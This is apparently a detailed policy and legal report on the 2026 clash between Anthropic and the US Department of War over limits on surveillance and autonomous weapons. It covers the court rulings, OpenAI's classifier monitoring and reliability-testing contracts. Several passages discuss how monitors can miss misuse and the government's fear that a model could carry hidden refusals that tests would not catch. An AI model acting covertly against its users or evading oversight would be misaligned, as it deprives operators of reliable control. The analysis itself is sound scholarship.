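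Classifiers can detect patterns across many requests, such as thousands of questions about named Americans, that no single refusal would reveal. So they are better at detecting mass surveillance than an autonomous weapon, whose requests may consist only of images to label. On a classified network, classifiers help a developer only if its staff are allowed to see the alerts. OpenAI says it will run and update its own classifiers and use them to verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. It also plans to involve engineers and safety researchers who have security clearances. If the contract works as OpenAI describes it, the company will have a much better view of how its models are used than Anthropic had.

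OpenAI also limits deployment to the cloud, so its models run on servers and not on "edge" devices, such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need the model on board. The limit does exclude drones that have to keep fighting after the enemy jams their radio link, since they can't depend on a distant server. But a drone with a working link could send its pictures to the server, receive a target and fire without any person taking part.

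Glover reports that an unnamed source made a similar point to The Verge. Much of the work of identifying and tracking targets happens in the cloud anyway, and mass surveillance involves so much data that it could hardly run anywhere else. The deployment limit therefore does almost nothing to prevent surveillance, though it may make surveillance easier to detect if OpenAI can see the traffic.

Mulligan called technical controls "often more reliable than contract clauses". That is plausible when software can recognise a use from the text or images it receives. But whether a weapon is fully autonomous depends on what people do after the model has answered, which OpenAI's software cannot observe. Engineers working alongside the military could observe it if officers gave them access.

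### The any-lawful-use policy

The Department has tried to remove such restrictions from all its AI contracts. Its January strategy gave officials until early July to put any-lawful-use language into every contract for AI services. It also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) interpreted the any-lawful-use rule to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard for force in general, with no higher standard for machines.

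Anthropic had already received the demand in the autumn of 2025, while discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform for its staff. The Department wanted the clause to cover its contractors and their subcontractors as well. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions.

The January order also applies to Google, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon when they sell AI services to the Department. None of them appears to have published a clause as detailed as OpenAI's, so it is hard to tell whether they negotiated any exclusions. OpenAI wrote that several other leading developers generally share its red lines, and asked the Department to offer all of them the same terms. In February, however, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. Both statements could be true if those companies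 have internal policies against certain uses but did not ask to include them in their contracts.

Companies that resell or host other developers' models can also take on conflicting obligations. If a cloud provider promises the Department any lawful use but has accepted a developer's usage policy that forbids two of those uses, it can't honour both. It would have to persuade the developer to drop the policy or stop offering the model to the Department.

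In June, the White House went beyond contract language and told national security agencies to ensure that no company is able to block the use of an AI system that the forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's approval. It also ordered agencies to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

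Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interpreted the order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* likewise saw it as an attempt to prevent more disputes like the one with Anthropic.

However, the literal wording of the rule on capability fits OpenAI's arrangement better than Anthropic's. Anthropic's policy gave it no way to switch off or alter a model in service. OpenAI says it controls the safety software around its models and can update its classifiers. If a classifier could block an officer's request, the government might conclude that OpenAI can "prevent use" of the system. OpenAI might then have to let officials approve its updates, or limit its classifiers to reporting forbidden uses rather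 than blocking them.

### What would happen after a breach

If the Department connected a model to a weapon in breach of Anthropic's terms, the officers involved would know, and the contractor that did the work might too. Anthropic would not see it in the prompts or the risk scores. Its staff might hear about it from a contractor, but even asking could harm the company. When an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's role in a military operation, Michael cited the question as one reason to consider the company a risk. Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

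OpenAI's cleared staff would have a better chance of noticing. But if what they saw was classified, they couldn't publish it and might not be able to tell most of their colleagues. Shoker suggested that the vague wording of the contract lets OpenAI's leaders avoid lying to employees if the military uses a model without their knowledge.

Congress could investigate without proving a breach in court, but a recent order may limit what it learns from suppliers. According to Crowell & Moring, President Trump told federal contractors in November 2026 to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch. The order also requires contractors to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged, and it covers subcontractors.

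A developer that discovers a breach might find it hard to enforce the restrictions. If it supplied the model through a contractor, it usually has no contract with the government. It could take action against the contractor, which is its own customer and may have done nothing wrong, or persuade the contractor to bring a claim. A company with a direct government agreement, such as OpenAI, is in a stronger position. People under surveillance or endangered by a weapon are not parties to the contract, so they would normally have to rely on other laws.

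Companies usually bring contract claims against the federal government in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally can't order an agency to stop using a product. Money is a poor remedy here because the Department would have paid for the model, so the developer would struggle to show a financial loss from one forbidden use. Secrecy could also end the case before the court considered damages. In 2011, in a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court granted neither side relief because a full trial would have exposed military secrets. Anthropic's 2026 lawsuits don't address these problems, since they concern the government's measures against the company and not a breach of its usage policy.

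The developer could also end the agreement, the remedy OpenAI names. If its own staff run the model in the cloud, it might be able to stop the service. Anthropic could not have done so with Claude Gov. The June directive makes termination harder for every developer. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* concluded that a company can't withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. The directive binds agencies, so its ban on withdrawal would apply to a company mainly through the terms agencies put into its contract.

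Publicity has had a more visible effect on these contracts than the threat of a lawsuit. Removals of the ChatGPT app rose by almost 300 per cent after OpenAI announced its agreement, and within days the company strengthened the terms on surveillance. But customers could object only because OpenAI had published the clause, and they are unlikely to hear about a secret breach.

A developer can also withhold its next model without needing a court to agree. The Department wants each new version within 30 days of release, so this could hurt the Department within months. The harm would depend on how easily the Department could replace that developer, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

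## What happened when Anthropic refused two military uses?

In February and March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its two exclusions, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. A court in California struck down one designation in August. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, so military contractors still can't use Claude in their work for the Department of War. Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

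### The talks

Judge Rita Lin's August order in the US District Court for the Northern District of California is the fullest public account of the dispute. She had the emails between the two sides, sworn statements from both sides, and the Department's memoranda.

In the autumn of 2025, the Department asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Between 4 December and 4 March, Dario Amodei and the Department's negotiator, Emil Michael, argued about the two exclusions by email and exchanged draft contract language. On 15 January, Amodei wrote that the guardrails Anthropic wanted came from the company's knowledge of how "these particular models behave", including how they fail. He added that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. He also offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier.

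The dispute soon became public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and in February he discussed them with the New York Times. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said the Department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a statement that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and did not suggest that the model was unsafe or insecure. But he insisted that no supplier would hold a veto over the Department, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct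 private production for national defence, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. However, he considered some uses "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

### The research offer

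In the same statement, Amodei mentioned Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability, but almost nothing else about the offer is public. He did not say when or to whom Anthropic made it, who would have paid for the research, what data the two sides would have shared, or how they would have measured success. He wrote only that the Department had not accepted, which could mean that it refused or never replied.

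Judge Lin quoted from the emails and described the February meeting in detail, but she did not mention the offer. It also does not appear in the passages she quoted from Michael's memorandum and declarations. Anthropic may have made the offer in the 46 or so pages of emails, or in conversation.

Anthropic sued over the government's measures against it. In the arguments that Lin described, the government did not claim that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so the courts had little reason to examine whether it was.

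The offer is still relevant because both statutes require the Secretary to find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Joint research would not have resolved Hegseth's objection to a supplier's veto. But if the Department's engineers had studied each new version of Claude with Anthropic's engineers, they would have had a better chance of finding any hidden restrictions. Such restrictions later became the government's main stated fear. Lin found no discussion of any less intrusive measure in the Department's records.

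### The orders and the designations

At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have stopped a maker of army boots from using Claude to write advertisements.

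Officials wrote the justification afterwards. On Monday, 2 March, the next working day, Michael completed a four-page memorandum on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March.

That same morning, Michael wrote to Amodei about Anthropic's latest draft: "I think we are very close here." He appears to have attached new contract language, and he said he was running out of time. The emails that Lin described end that day, and she did not say what the two sides still disagreed about. Also on 4 March, the news site The Information published an internal memo in which Amodei had called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal with the Department "safety theater". It is unclear whether the memo's publication affected the talks.

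On 5 March, the Department's chief information officer told its units to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. It expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Department, and said the total cost in 2026 could reach several billion dollars.

### Anthropic's case

A developer has seen its model fail in more ways than any customer has. If the maker of the aircraft-labelling model knows that it confuses airliners with bombers in heavy rain, the air force should want to know too. A contract term that rules out firing in heavy rain is one way to make sure everyone hears about the problem. Amodei presented the limit on autonomous weapons in this way.

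The Department had also worked under both exclusions for about two years without treating them as a danger. During that time, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin found no record that it had identified any supply chain risk from the company before 2 March. Anthropic could not alter or shut down a deployed model, so it could not have enforced its restrictions during a battle. It also kept offering to hand the work to a competitor, which a company that wanted control over military operations would be unlikely to do.

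Anthropic's case was weaker where it went beyond reliability. The company also said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", which gave the Department some reason to doubt that better test results would settle the dispute. Lin's account mentions no error rate at which Anthropic would have lifted the limit on weapons. Without an agreed figure, the Department would have had to wait until Anthropic was satisfied.

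### The Department's case

Hegseth first argued that a supplier's disapproval should not prevent a lawful use that commanders think necessary, because the president and Congress, unlike a software company, answer to voters for how the country fights. This argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's restrictions were sensible, since the next supplier's might not be.

Michael also argued in his memorandum that the dispute had begun as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" and had grown into an unacceptable threat. His reasons were that Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, used the negotiations for publicity, and questioned a use of Claude that its own terms allowed.

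The government later focused on future models. In a filing that Lin quoted, it argued that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic could secretly change a new model before delivery to follow the company's own views on morals and policy. This is also an argument about reliability, because a model that refuses to label an aircraft fails a crew under attack as much as one that labels it wrongly.

Tests before deployment might miss such a refusal, as they can miss a planted fault. A new Claude model could answer 3,000 ordinary military prompts and still refuse in a rare situation that none of them covered. Lawfare argued in an early analysis that the designation had serious legal problems, but it accepted that Claude raised some concerns about vendor reliability from the government's point of view.

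Other parts of the Department's case were weak. Michael based the claim about approving operations on the meeting of 4 December. He said Anthropic wanted the Department to call it for exceptions. Lin described this as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. Asking for such calls does not suggest that a company would secretly tamper with its product.

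The government also dropped its most alarming claim, that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Michael had made this claim in his memorandum and in a declaration of 17 March. A week later, he wrote only about the risk in new versions, and the government later told the court that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". The original claim was based on a mistake about how Anthropic supplies its models.

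Lin saw several of the government's actions as inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. One was Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential. This is the least convincing of her examples, because a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts. The email of 4 March is much harder to reconcile with such a fear. If Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of any contract, signing a new one would not have made the Department safer. She also pointed to news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Department, had begun to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

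### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because the Department had invoked two statutes, Lawfare explained in its coverage of a hearing before Lin. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, after worrying in 2010 that foreign suppliers could plant faults in military computer systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The statutes have similar definitions, but the courts decided the two cases on the wording that differs.

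| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk? | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| By doing what? | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority in Washington |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 (25 September 2026) |

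### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin concluded that Anthropic did not fit the first definition. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts, such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. In her view, a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on particular terms. If it did, the Secretary could designate any company he found difficult, and the limits Congress placed on this power would have no effect.

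She also found that the Department had skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither his determination nor his letters to Congress discussed any. Under the Department's regulations, the Under Secretary for Intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

On free speech, the government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without saying so publicly. Lin disagreed because nobody at the Department had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and because Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech. She also held that it had denied Anthropic due process by giving it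 no chance to respond first. With advance notice, Anthropic could have corrected the mistake about remote access.

Lin ruled against Anthropic on a few points, including its claim that the president had no authority to issue his order. She also said the Department could choose another supplier. She objected to the sweeping penalties, including Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The government conceded that he had no legal authority for that ban.

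### How the appeals court read "manipulate"

The Washington case went worse for Anthropic from the start. On 8 April, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during a war.

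The judges differed at a hearing on 19 May. Gregory Katsas stressed that the Department would soon need a new version of Claude, which would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Neomi Rao described Claude as "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

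Katsas wrote the September opinion, and Rao joined him. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* details their reasoning, which starts from Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The majority held that this training manipulates the design and operation of the product. They read "manipulate" neutrally, as "arrange, operate, or control", according to the passage Anthropic later quoted in its request for a rehearing. On that reading, a developer manipulates its model whenever it shapes what the model will do.

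ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It was enough that the Department reasonably feared that a later version of Claude would refuse authorised work.

The majority also accepted that less intrusive measures were unavailable. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had argued in May that once the court set aside the idea of remote control, the only remaining fear was that Anthropic might build in limits that the Department's tests would miss. He told the judges that a "never-before-used blacklisting authority" was an excessive response to that fear, according to Courthouse News. The majority let Hegseth choose a "clean break" over a slow and uncertain review of each system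 that used Claude.

Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious acts, so it should cover only similar conduct, such as secret or deceptive tampering. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the statute does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The majority could reply that Congress wrote "any person" in this statute but had written "an adversary" in the other, which suggests that it wanted a broader rule.

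The broad reading has a serious drawback, however, because it also covers many other companies. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so by the majority's definition they all manipulate their products. National Law Review warned that the government could also designate an ordinary software company that can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. The main protection left would be the Secretary's judgment about which suppliers to trust.

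### Where the two courts conflict

The two statutes define a supply chain risk differently, so the same conduct could qualify under one and not the other. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the two courts disagreed about speech and fair procedure, and the different definitions don't explain that disagreement.

On speech, the majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused the contract term. They noted that the Department had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Amodei published his criticisms. Lin, by contrast, concluded from the continuing talks that the government was willing to make a quiet deal once it had punished Anthropic in public. She was also reviewing the announcements of 27 February, which contain the most hostile language, whereas the Washington case concerned the formal designation under section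 4713.

On procedure, the majority thought the need to act quickly justified the Department in hearing from Anthropic only after it had acted. Lin found no emergency, because the Department decides when to install a new model. Anthropic had also pointed out that the Department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government could answer that removing Claude overnight during a war would have been dangerous too. That explains the delay, but not why the Department couldn't have used a week of that time to hear from Anthropic.

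### The appeals

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. It also argued that the ruling conflicted with the circuit's earlier decisions on due process, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The second argument may be more promising. In August, the same court decided that the government should have given the company Hesai notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company, and Lin relied on that decision.

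Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, was among those who supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). The full court had not ruled by that date.

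In the California case, the government asked the Ninth Circuit in April to overturn a preliminary injunction that Lin had issued in March. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August decision may have made the appeal moot, since a final judgment normally replaces a preliminary order. To get her findings on retaliation reversed, the government would probably have to appeal the final judgment.

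For now, each ruling applies to its own designation. The Department can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the Department, but the Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Contractors may still find it hard to tell what the ban covers. One unclear case, raised in National Law Review, is an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a military contract.

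### What remains open for other developers

A developer can still decline to sell a model for a use it considers too dangerous. Neither court questioned that or the Department's right to buy elsewhere. The main uncertainty is whether the Defense Production Act allows the government to demand a model without its maker's restrictions. Hegseth threatened to use the Act but did not, so no court has decided the question.

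If the developer does sell the model, a good technical reason for a restriction may not protect the developer. Evidence that a model often fails at a task would help show the developer's good faith under section 3252, but good faith makes no difference under section 4713 as the majority read it. Even if a developer proved that its model mislabels one aircraft in ten, the Secretary could still treat a trained refusal to label aircraft as a supply chain risk.

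This could affect ordinary safety features. Suppose the developer trains the aircraft model to give no label when a radar picture is unlike anything in its training data. EASA and Daedalean wanted a monitor to do much the same for their camera system. An engineer would see the refusal as a way to avoid dangerous guesses, but it also stops the model from performing a task the air force might want. The developer would be safer if the air force had agreed to the feature in the specification than if the developer added it to a later version without asking, because the majority were concerned about refusals of work that the contract allowed.

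The outcome is less certain for a developer that relies only on a contract term and trains no refusals into its model. A contract term does not change how a product works, so it is harder to describe as manipulation. Anthropic's two exclusions were only contractual, but the majority could point to other refusals that the company trains into Claude. So the majority did not have to decide what would happen to a developer that trains none, and such a developer would be hard to find.

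A developer also takes a risk by explaining its refusal. Lin held that the First Amendment protected what Anthropic told the Department about its limits, in private as well as in public. But the majority in Washington attributed the designation to the refusal itself, and a developer that refuses a term and explains why will find it hard to prove whether the government punished the refusal or the explanation.

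## When does research work better than a restriction, and when worse?

Research works better than a restriction when people object to a use because the system makes too many mistakes, and testers can count those mistakes before anyone relies on the system. A restriction works better when people would still object even if the system made no mistakes, or when collecting the evidence would take longer than the customer is willing to wait. A contract can combine the two by forbidding a use until the system passes an agreed test.

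| | Research partnership | Use restriction |
|---|---|---|
| What does it govern? | The system, by measuring or reducing its failures | The use, by limiting what the customer may do |
| Who decides? | Both sides choose the questions; the customer decides what to do about the answers | The developer proposes the limit; the customer accepts it or buys elsewhere |
| What evidence does it need? | Often thousands of trials in the right conditions | None at first; a reasonable doubt is enough |
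| How can anyone see compliance? | From the test results, if the testers share them | Mostly from the customer's own staff, especially on classified networks |
| How long does it last? | A result lasts until the model or its conditions change; a method can last longer | Until the contract ends or the parties change it |
| How does it fail? | The tests miss a weakness, or nobody acts on a bad result | The customer breaks, reinterprets or refuses the term |

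A restriction takes effect as soon as both sides sign, so it protects people while evidence is still scarce. But it doesn't improve the system. If the aircraft-labelling model confuses airliners with bombers, a ban on firing without an operator leaves the operator with the same bad labels, and only research can correct them. A restriction can also cause deaths if it stays in force after the system becomes more accurate than the people it would replace.

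### Which objections evidence can answer

Suppose a developer forbids a use because its model is wrong one time in 100. If later tests show that a new version is wrong less than one time in 100,000, the developer no longer has that reason for the restriction.

Better test results would strengthen Amodei's objection to the mass surveillance of Americans, because a more accurate model would assemble a more complete picture of anyone's life from scattered records.

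The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology supported Anthropic in the Washington case. In their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), they warned that AI surveillance can invade privacy, discourage people from speaking freely and make discriminatory profiling easier. Research might reduce discriminatory profiling if a system wrongly flags one group more often than another. But when someone stays away from a protest because the government can identify everyone there, the harm depends on the system working well.

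Reliability still matters a little for surveillance. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Tests could measure how often that happens, but they would address only accidental surveillance.

A change in the law could do more. The ACLU and CDT argued that no statute stops agencies from buying data about Americans that they would otherwise need a warrant or court order to obtain. If Congress required a warrant for these purchases, an any-lawful-use clause would no longer allow them without one, and Anthropic would have less need for its own restriction.

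The limit on fully autonomous weapons rests on both kinds of reasons. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's models are too unreliable to power them. Testing could resolve that part of his objection. He added that, without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgment of trained troops. Even if a weapon rarely mislabelled aircraft, people might still be unable to stop it in time, and it could still be unclear who was responsible for a wrongful shot. The government would have to create those safeguards through training, procedures and law.

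Other people have objections that neither tests nor safeguards could remove. Stop Killer Robots opposes letting machines choose human targets, no matter how accurate the machines are. The Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) takes a similar view of nuclear weapons, arguing that some decisions must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making".

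A developer that asks for a restriction should therefore say which of these reasons it has. If the reason is unreliability, it should also state the error rate it would accept.

### A restriction that ends with a test

For example, an air force could buy the aircraft-labelling model to assist its operators. The contract could forbid the system to act without an operator until joint tests show that it wrongly identifies fewer than one in 1,000 (an illustrative figure) civilian or friendly aircraft as hostile.

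The air force sets the error threshold, because it answers for the people the system might kill, and the developer accepts it by signing. The right threshold depends on how many aircraft the system will encounter. At a site that 200 airliners pass each day, a system that mislabels one airliner in 1,000 as hostile would do so every five days. Nobody would accept that if the label could trigger a missile launch. At a remote site that one airliner passes each month, the same system would make this mistake about once in 83 years. The air force therefore applies the threshold of one in 1,000 only to remote sites.

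The parties also agree on the number of trials. About 3,000 encounters without an error would be enough, but a good model that errs only once in 10,000 encounters would have a 26 per cent chance of failing. If the parties instead require 6,300 encounters and allow two errors, the test is just as hard for a bad model to pass, while the good one passes about 97 per cent of the time. They need a second threshold for missed enemies, because a model that labelled every aircraft friendly would pass the first.

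In the trials, a test unit independent of the air force's purchasing office runs the model silently alongside human operators, then establishes what each aircraft was. Airliners rarely pass the remote sites, so the unit has to collect most encounters elsewhere and show that the radar, weather and traffic there are similar enough.

The unit withholds some recordings for the test and gives the rest to the developer's engineers, who use them to find out why the model fails and to retrain it. The developer can then contribute its knowledge without evaluating its own product.

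The count of test encounters restarts at zero with each new version. If the test unit records 70 independent encounters a day, it needs 90 days to reach 6,300. If the developer releases a version every four months, the air force would have about one month of unsupervised use before the next release. It could keep the approved version in service for this one purpose while the new version is tested.

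The unit could retest a model in hours by replaying the sealed recordings, as long as the developer had not learned what was in them. But repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad model passes. A version with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the developer submits five such versions and the unit tests each on fresh encounters, the chance that at least one passes is about 23 per cent. The contract could require a larger test after each failure.

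The parties are most likely to disagree about individual trials. Suppose the model labels an airliner hostile when the airliner's identification signal is off, and the developer argues that this was outside the agreed conditions. When the contract allows only two errors, the decision on whether to count this one could determine the result. The parties could send the dispute to three engineers, one chosen by each side and the third by the other two, who would have 14 days to decide. The operator would stay in place until they did.

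Passing the test would permit unsupervised use only in the conditions the testers covered. If an enemy jammed the radar in a way the testers had not tried, the air force would have to bring the operator back. This is a serious limitation, since an attack may be when the air force most wants the system to act alone. The contract could let a named senior official suspend the restriction in an emergency, but the official would then be accepting a risk that nobody had measured.

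### Whether this removes the supplier's veto

Pete Hegseth's main objection was that no supplier should hold a veto over the Department of War. The arrangement in the example answers most of the practical objection, because the developer has little power after it signs. It can't raise the threshold or decide whether the model has passed, and no officer has to call the developer for permission during an attack.

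It doesn't fully answer the objection of principle, because the air force has still promised a company not to do something the law allows. But the air force chose the threshold itself and could have bought from someone else. It has also lost very little if it would have wanted the same evidence anyway.

A developer could still obtain a veto by insisting on a threshold that nobody can test. Suppose it demanded no more than one wrongful identification in ten years at the busy site, or one in 730,000 encounters. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 2.2 million encounters without an error, which would take 30 years to collect at that site. The threshold may be reasonable for a weapon near an airport, but the two sides would in effect have agreed to a ban. Before they sign, they should therefore work out how long the test will take.

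The parties could partly address the government's later fear of hidden refusals by recording an error whenever the system refuses to label an aircraft. But that wouldn't protect a developer from the Washington court's broad reading of "manipulate".

The Department would probably reject this condition from a developer under its any-lawful-use policy. But it could write the condition into its own specification, as buyers often do with performance requirements. The condition would then not be imposed by a supplier, but the Department could also drop it without asking anyone. A developer would have to decide whether it trusted the Department enough to accept that.

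No similar compromise is available for mass surveillance, because the objection to it holds at any error rate. Somebody has to decide whether the government may do it at all.

### Whether developers should set the limits

Amodei argues for a developer's limits on the grounds that the developer knows best how its model fails. That is a strong reason for a temporary limit, but knowing the error rate doesn't determine how many errors are acceptable. For the aircraft model, someone has to weigh the lives of passengers on an airliner against the lives of people who would die if a hostile aircraft got through, and a software company has no special authority to make that choice. The company's knowledge of its model is even less relevant to mass surveillance.

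Developers also set different limits. If one company refuses a use and another allows it, the Department can switch to the second, and the people the first company wanted to protect are no safer.

### Whether elected governments should decide all lawful uses

President Trump argued the opposite on 27 February 2026, accusing Anthropic of forcing the Department to obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), a court filing by four technology associations, quotes the remark. Hegseth took the same position in the negotiations. The strength of this position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic.

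The associations replied that this was a dispute over commercial contract terms. TechNet argued that if an agency can turn such a dispute into a finding about national security, companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk. Many of the associations' members are government contractors, so they have an obvious interest. But the warning also matters for reliability, because a government with fewer suppliers would find it harder to replace a model that performs badly.

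Another reply is that the executive is only one part of an elected government. The Department can truthfully call a use lawful even if Congress has never considered it.

The Department says it doesn't want either of the uses that Anthropic refused. According to a news report on Newswav, Sean Parnell, a Department official, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, limits on these uses would do little to constrain it. But what his first assurance covers depends on whether mass surveillance includes the analysis of purchased data. The second describes current intentions, which a later Secretary could change.

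### Whether legislatures should write the limits

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, has argued that "Congress is behind" in setting limits on AI (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use*, 2026). In October 2026, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* also urged Congress to include limits in the annual defence bill.

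A statute would apply to every supplier's model, so the Department could not avoid the limit by changing suppliers. The public could also read it, and elected representatives would have made the moral choices in it. Legislation is therefore the best of the three approaches for surveillance, where research can't settle the question and a contract depends on one company's resolve. It is less suited to setting error rates, because the right figure varies by site and weapon. Congress could instead require the Department to set a figure before testing and report the result.

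Senate Democrats began drafting limits soon after the dispute, Axios reported in March (*Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying*, 2026). Slotkin introduced her AI Guardrails Act that month, presenting it as a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, to spy on Americans, and to kill with autonomous weapons without human authorization. The last ban is looser than it sounds because the bill requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Responsible Statecraft, and the Department's own directive leaves that phrase undefined. The Secretary could also grant a short waiver, according to Modern Action, which still listed the bill as in committee in August.

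Kirsten Gillibrand's bill comes closest to the conditional restriction in the example. She introduced it on 2 June in the U.S. Senate as the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It covers "high-consequence" uses, including autonomous weapons and AI that supports lethal targeting. A senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Department had completed several steps before it deployed such a system:

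- realistic tests of reliability, including against an enemy where feasible;
- a legal review;
- a record of the system's known limitations and the ways it fails;
- procedures for operators to override or stop it;
- continuous monitoring after deployment.

The Secretary would normally have to send Congress a notice and a summary of the tests 15 days before the first deployment of each category of use. In extraordinary circumstances, he could send them up to 48 hours after deployment. These approval rules set no maximum failure rate, so an official could approve a system after weak results, but Congress would learn what the tests had found. A commentator told Responsible Statecraft that it was "misleading" to suggest the proposed legislation would prohibit the military from using AI, and Gillibrand's approval process supports that view.

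Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 8 June, deals more directly with new versions. It would require the Department to monitor AI-enabled weapons for changes in their design or surroundings that call for more testing or legal review. A named commander would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI had contributed. If a drone lost its communications, it would not be allowed to select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. That rule would apply even to a drone that had passed every test, so research could not lift it.

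### The defence bill for 2027

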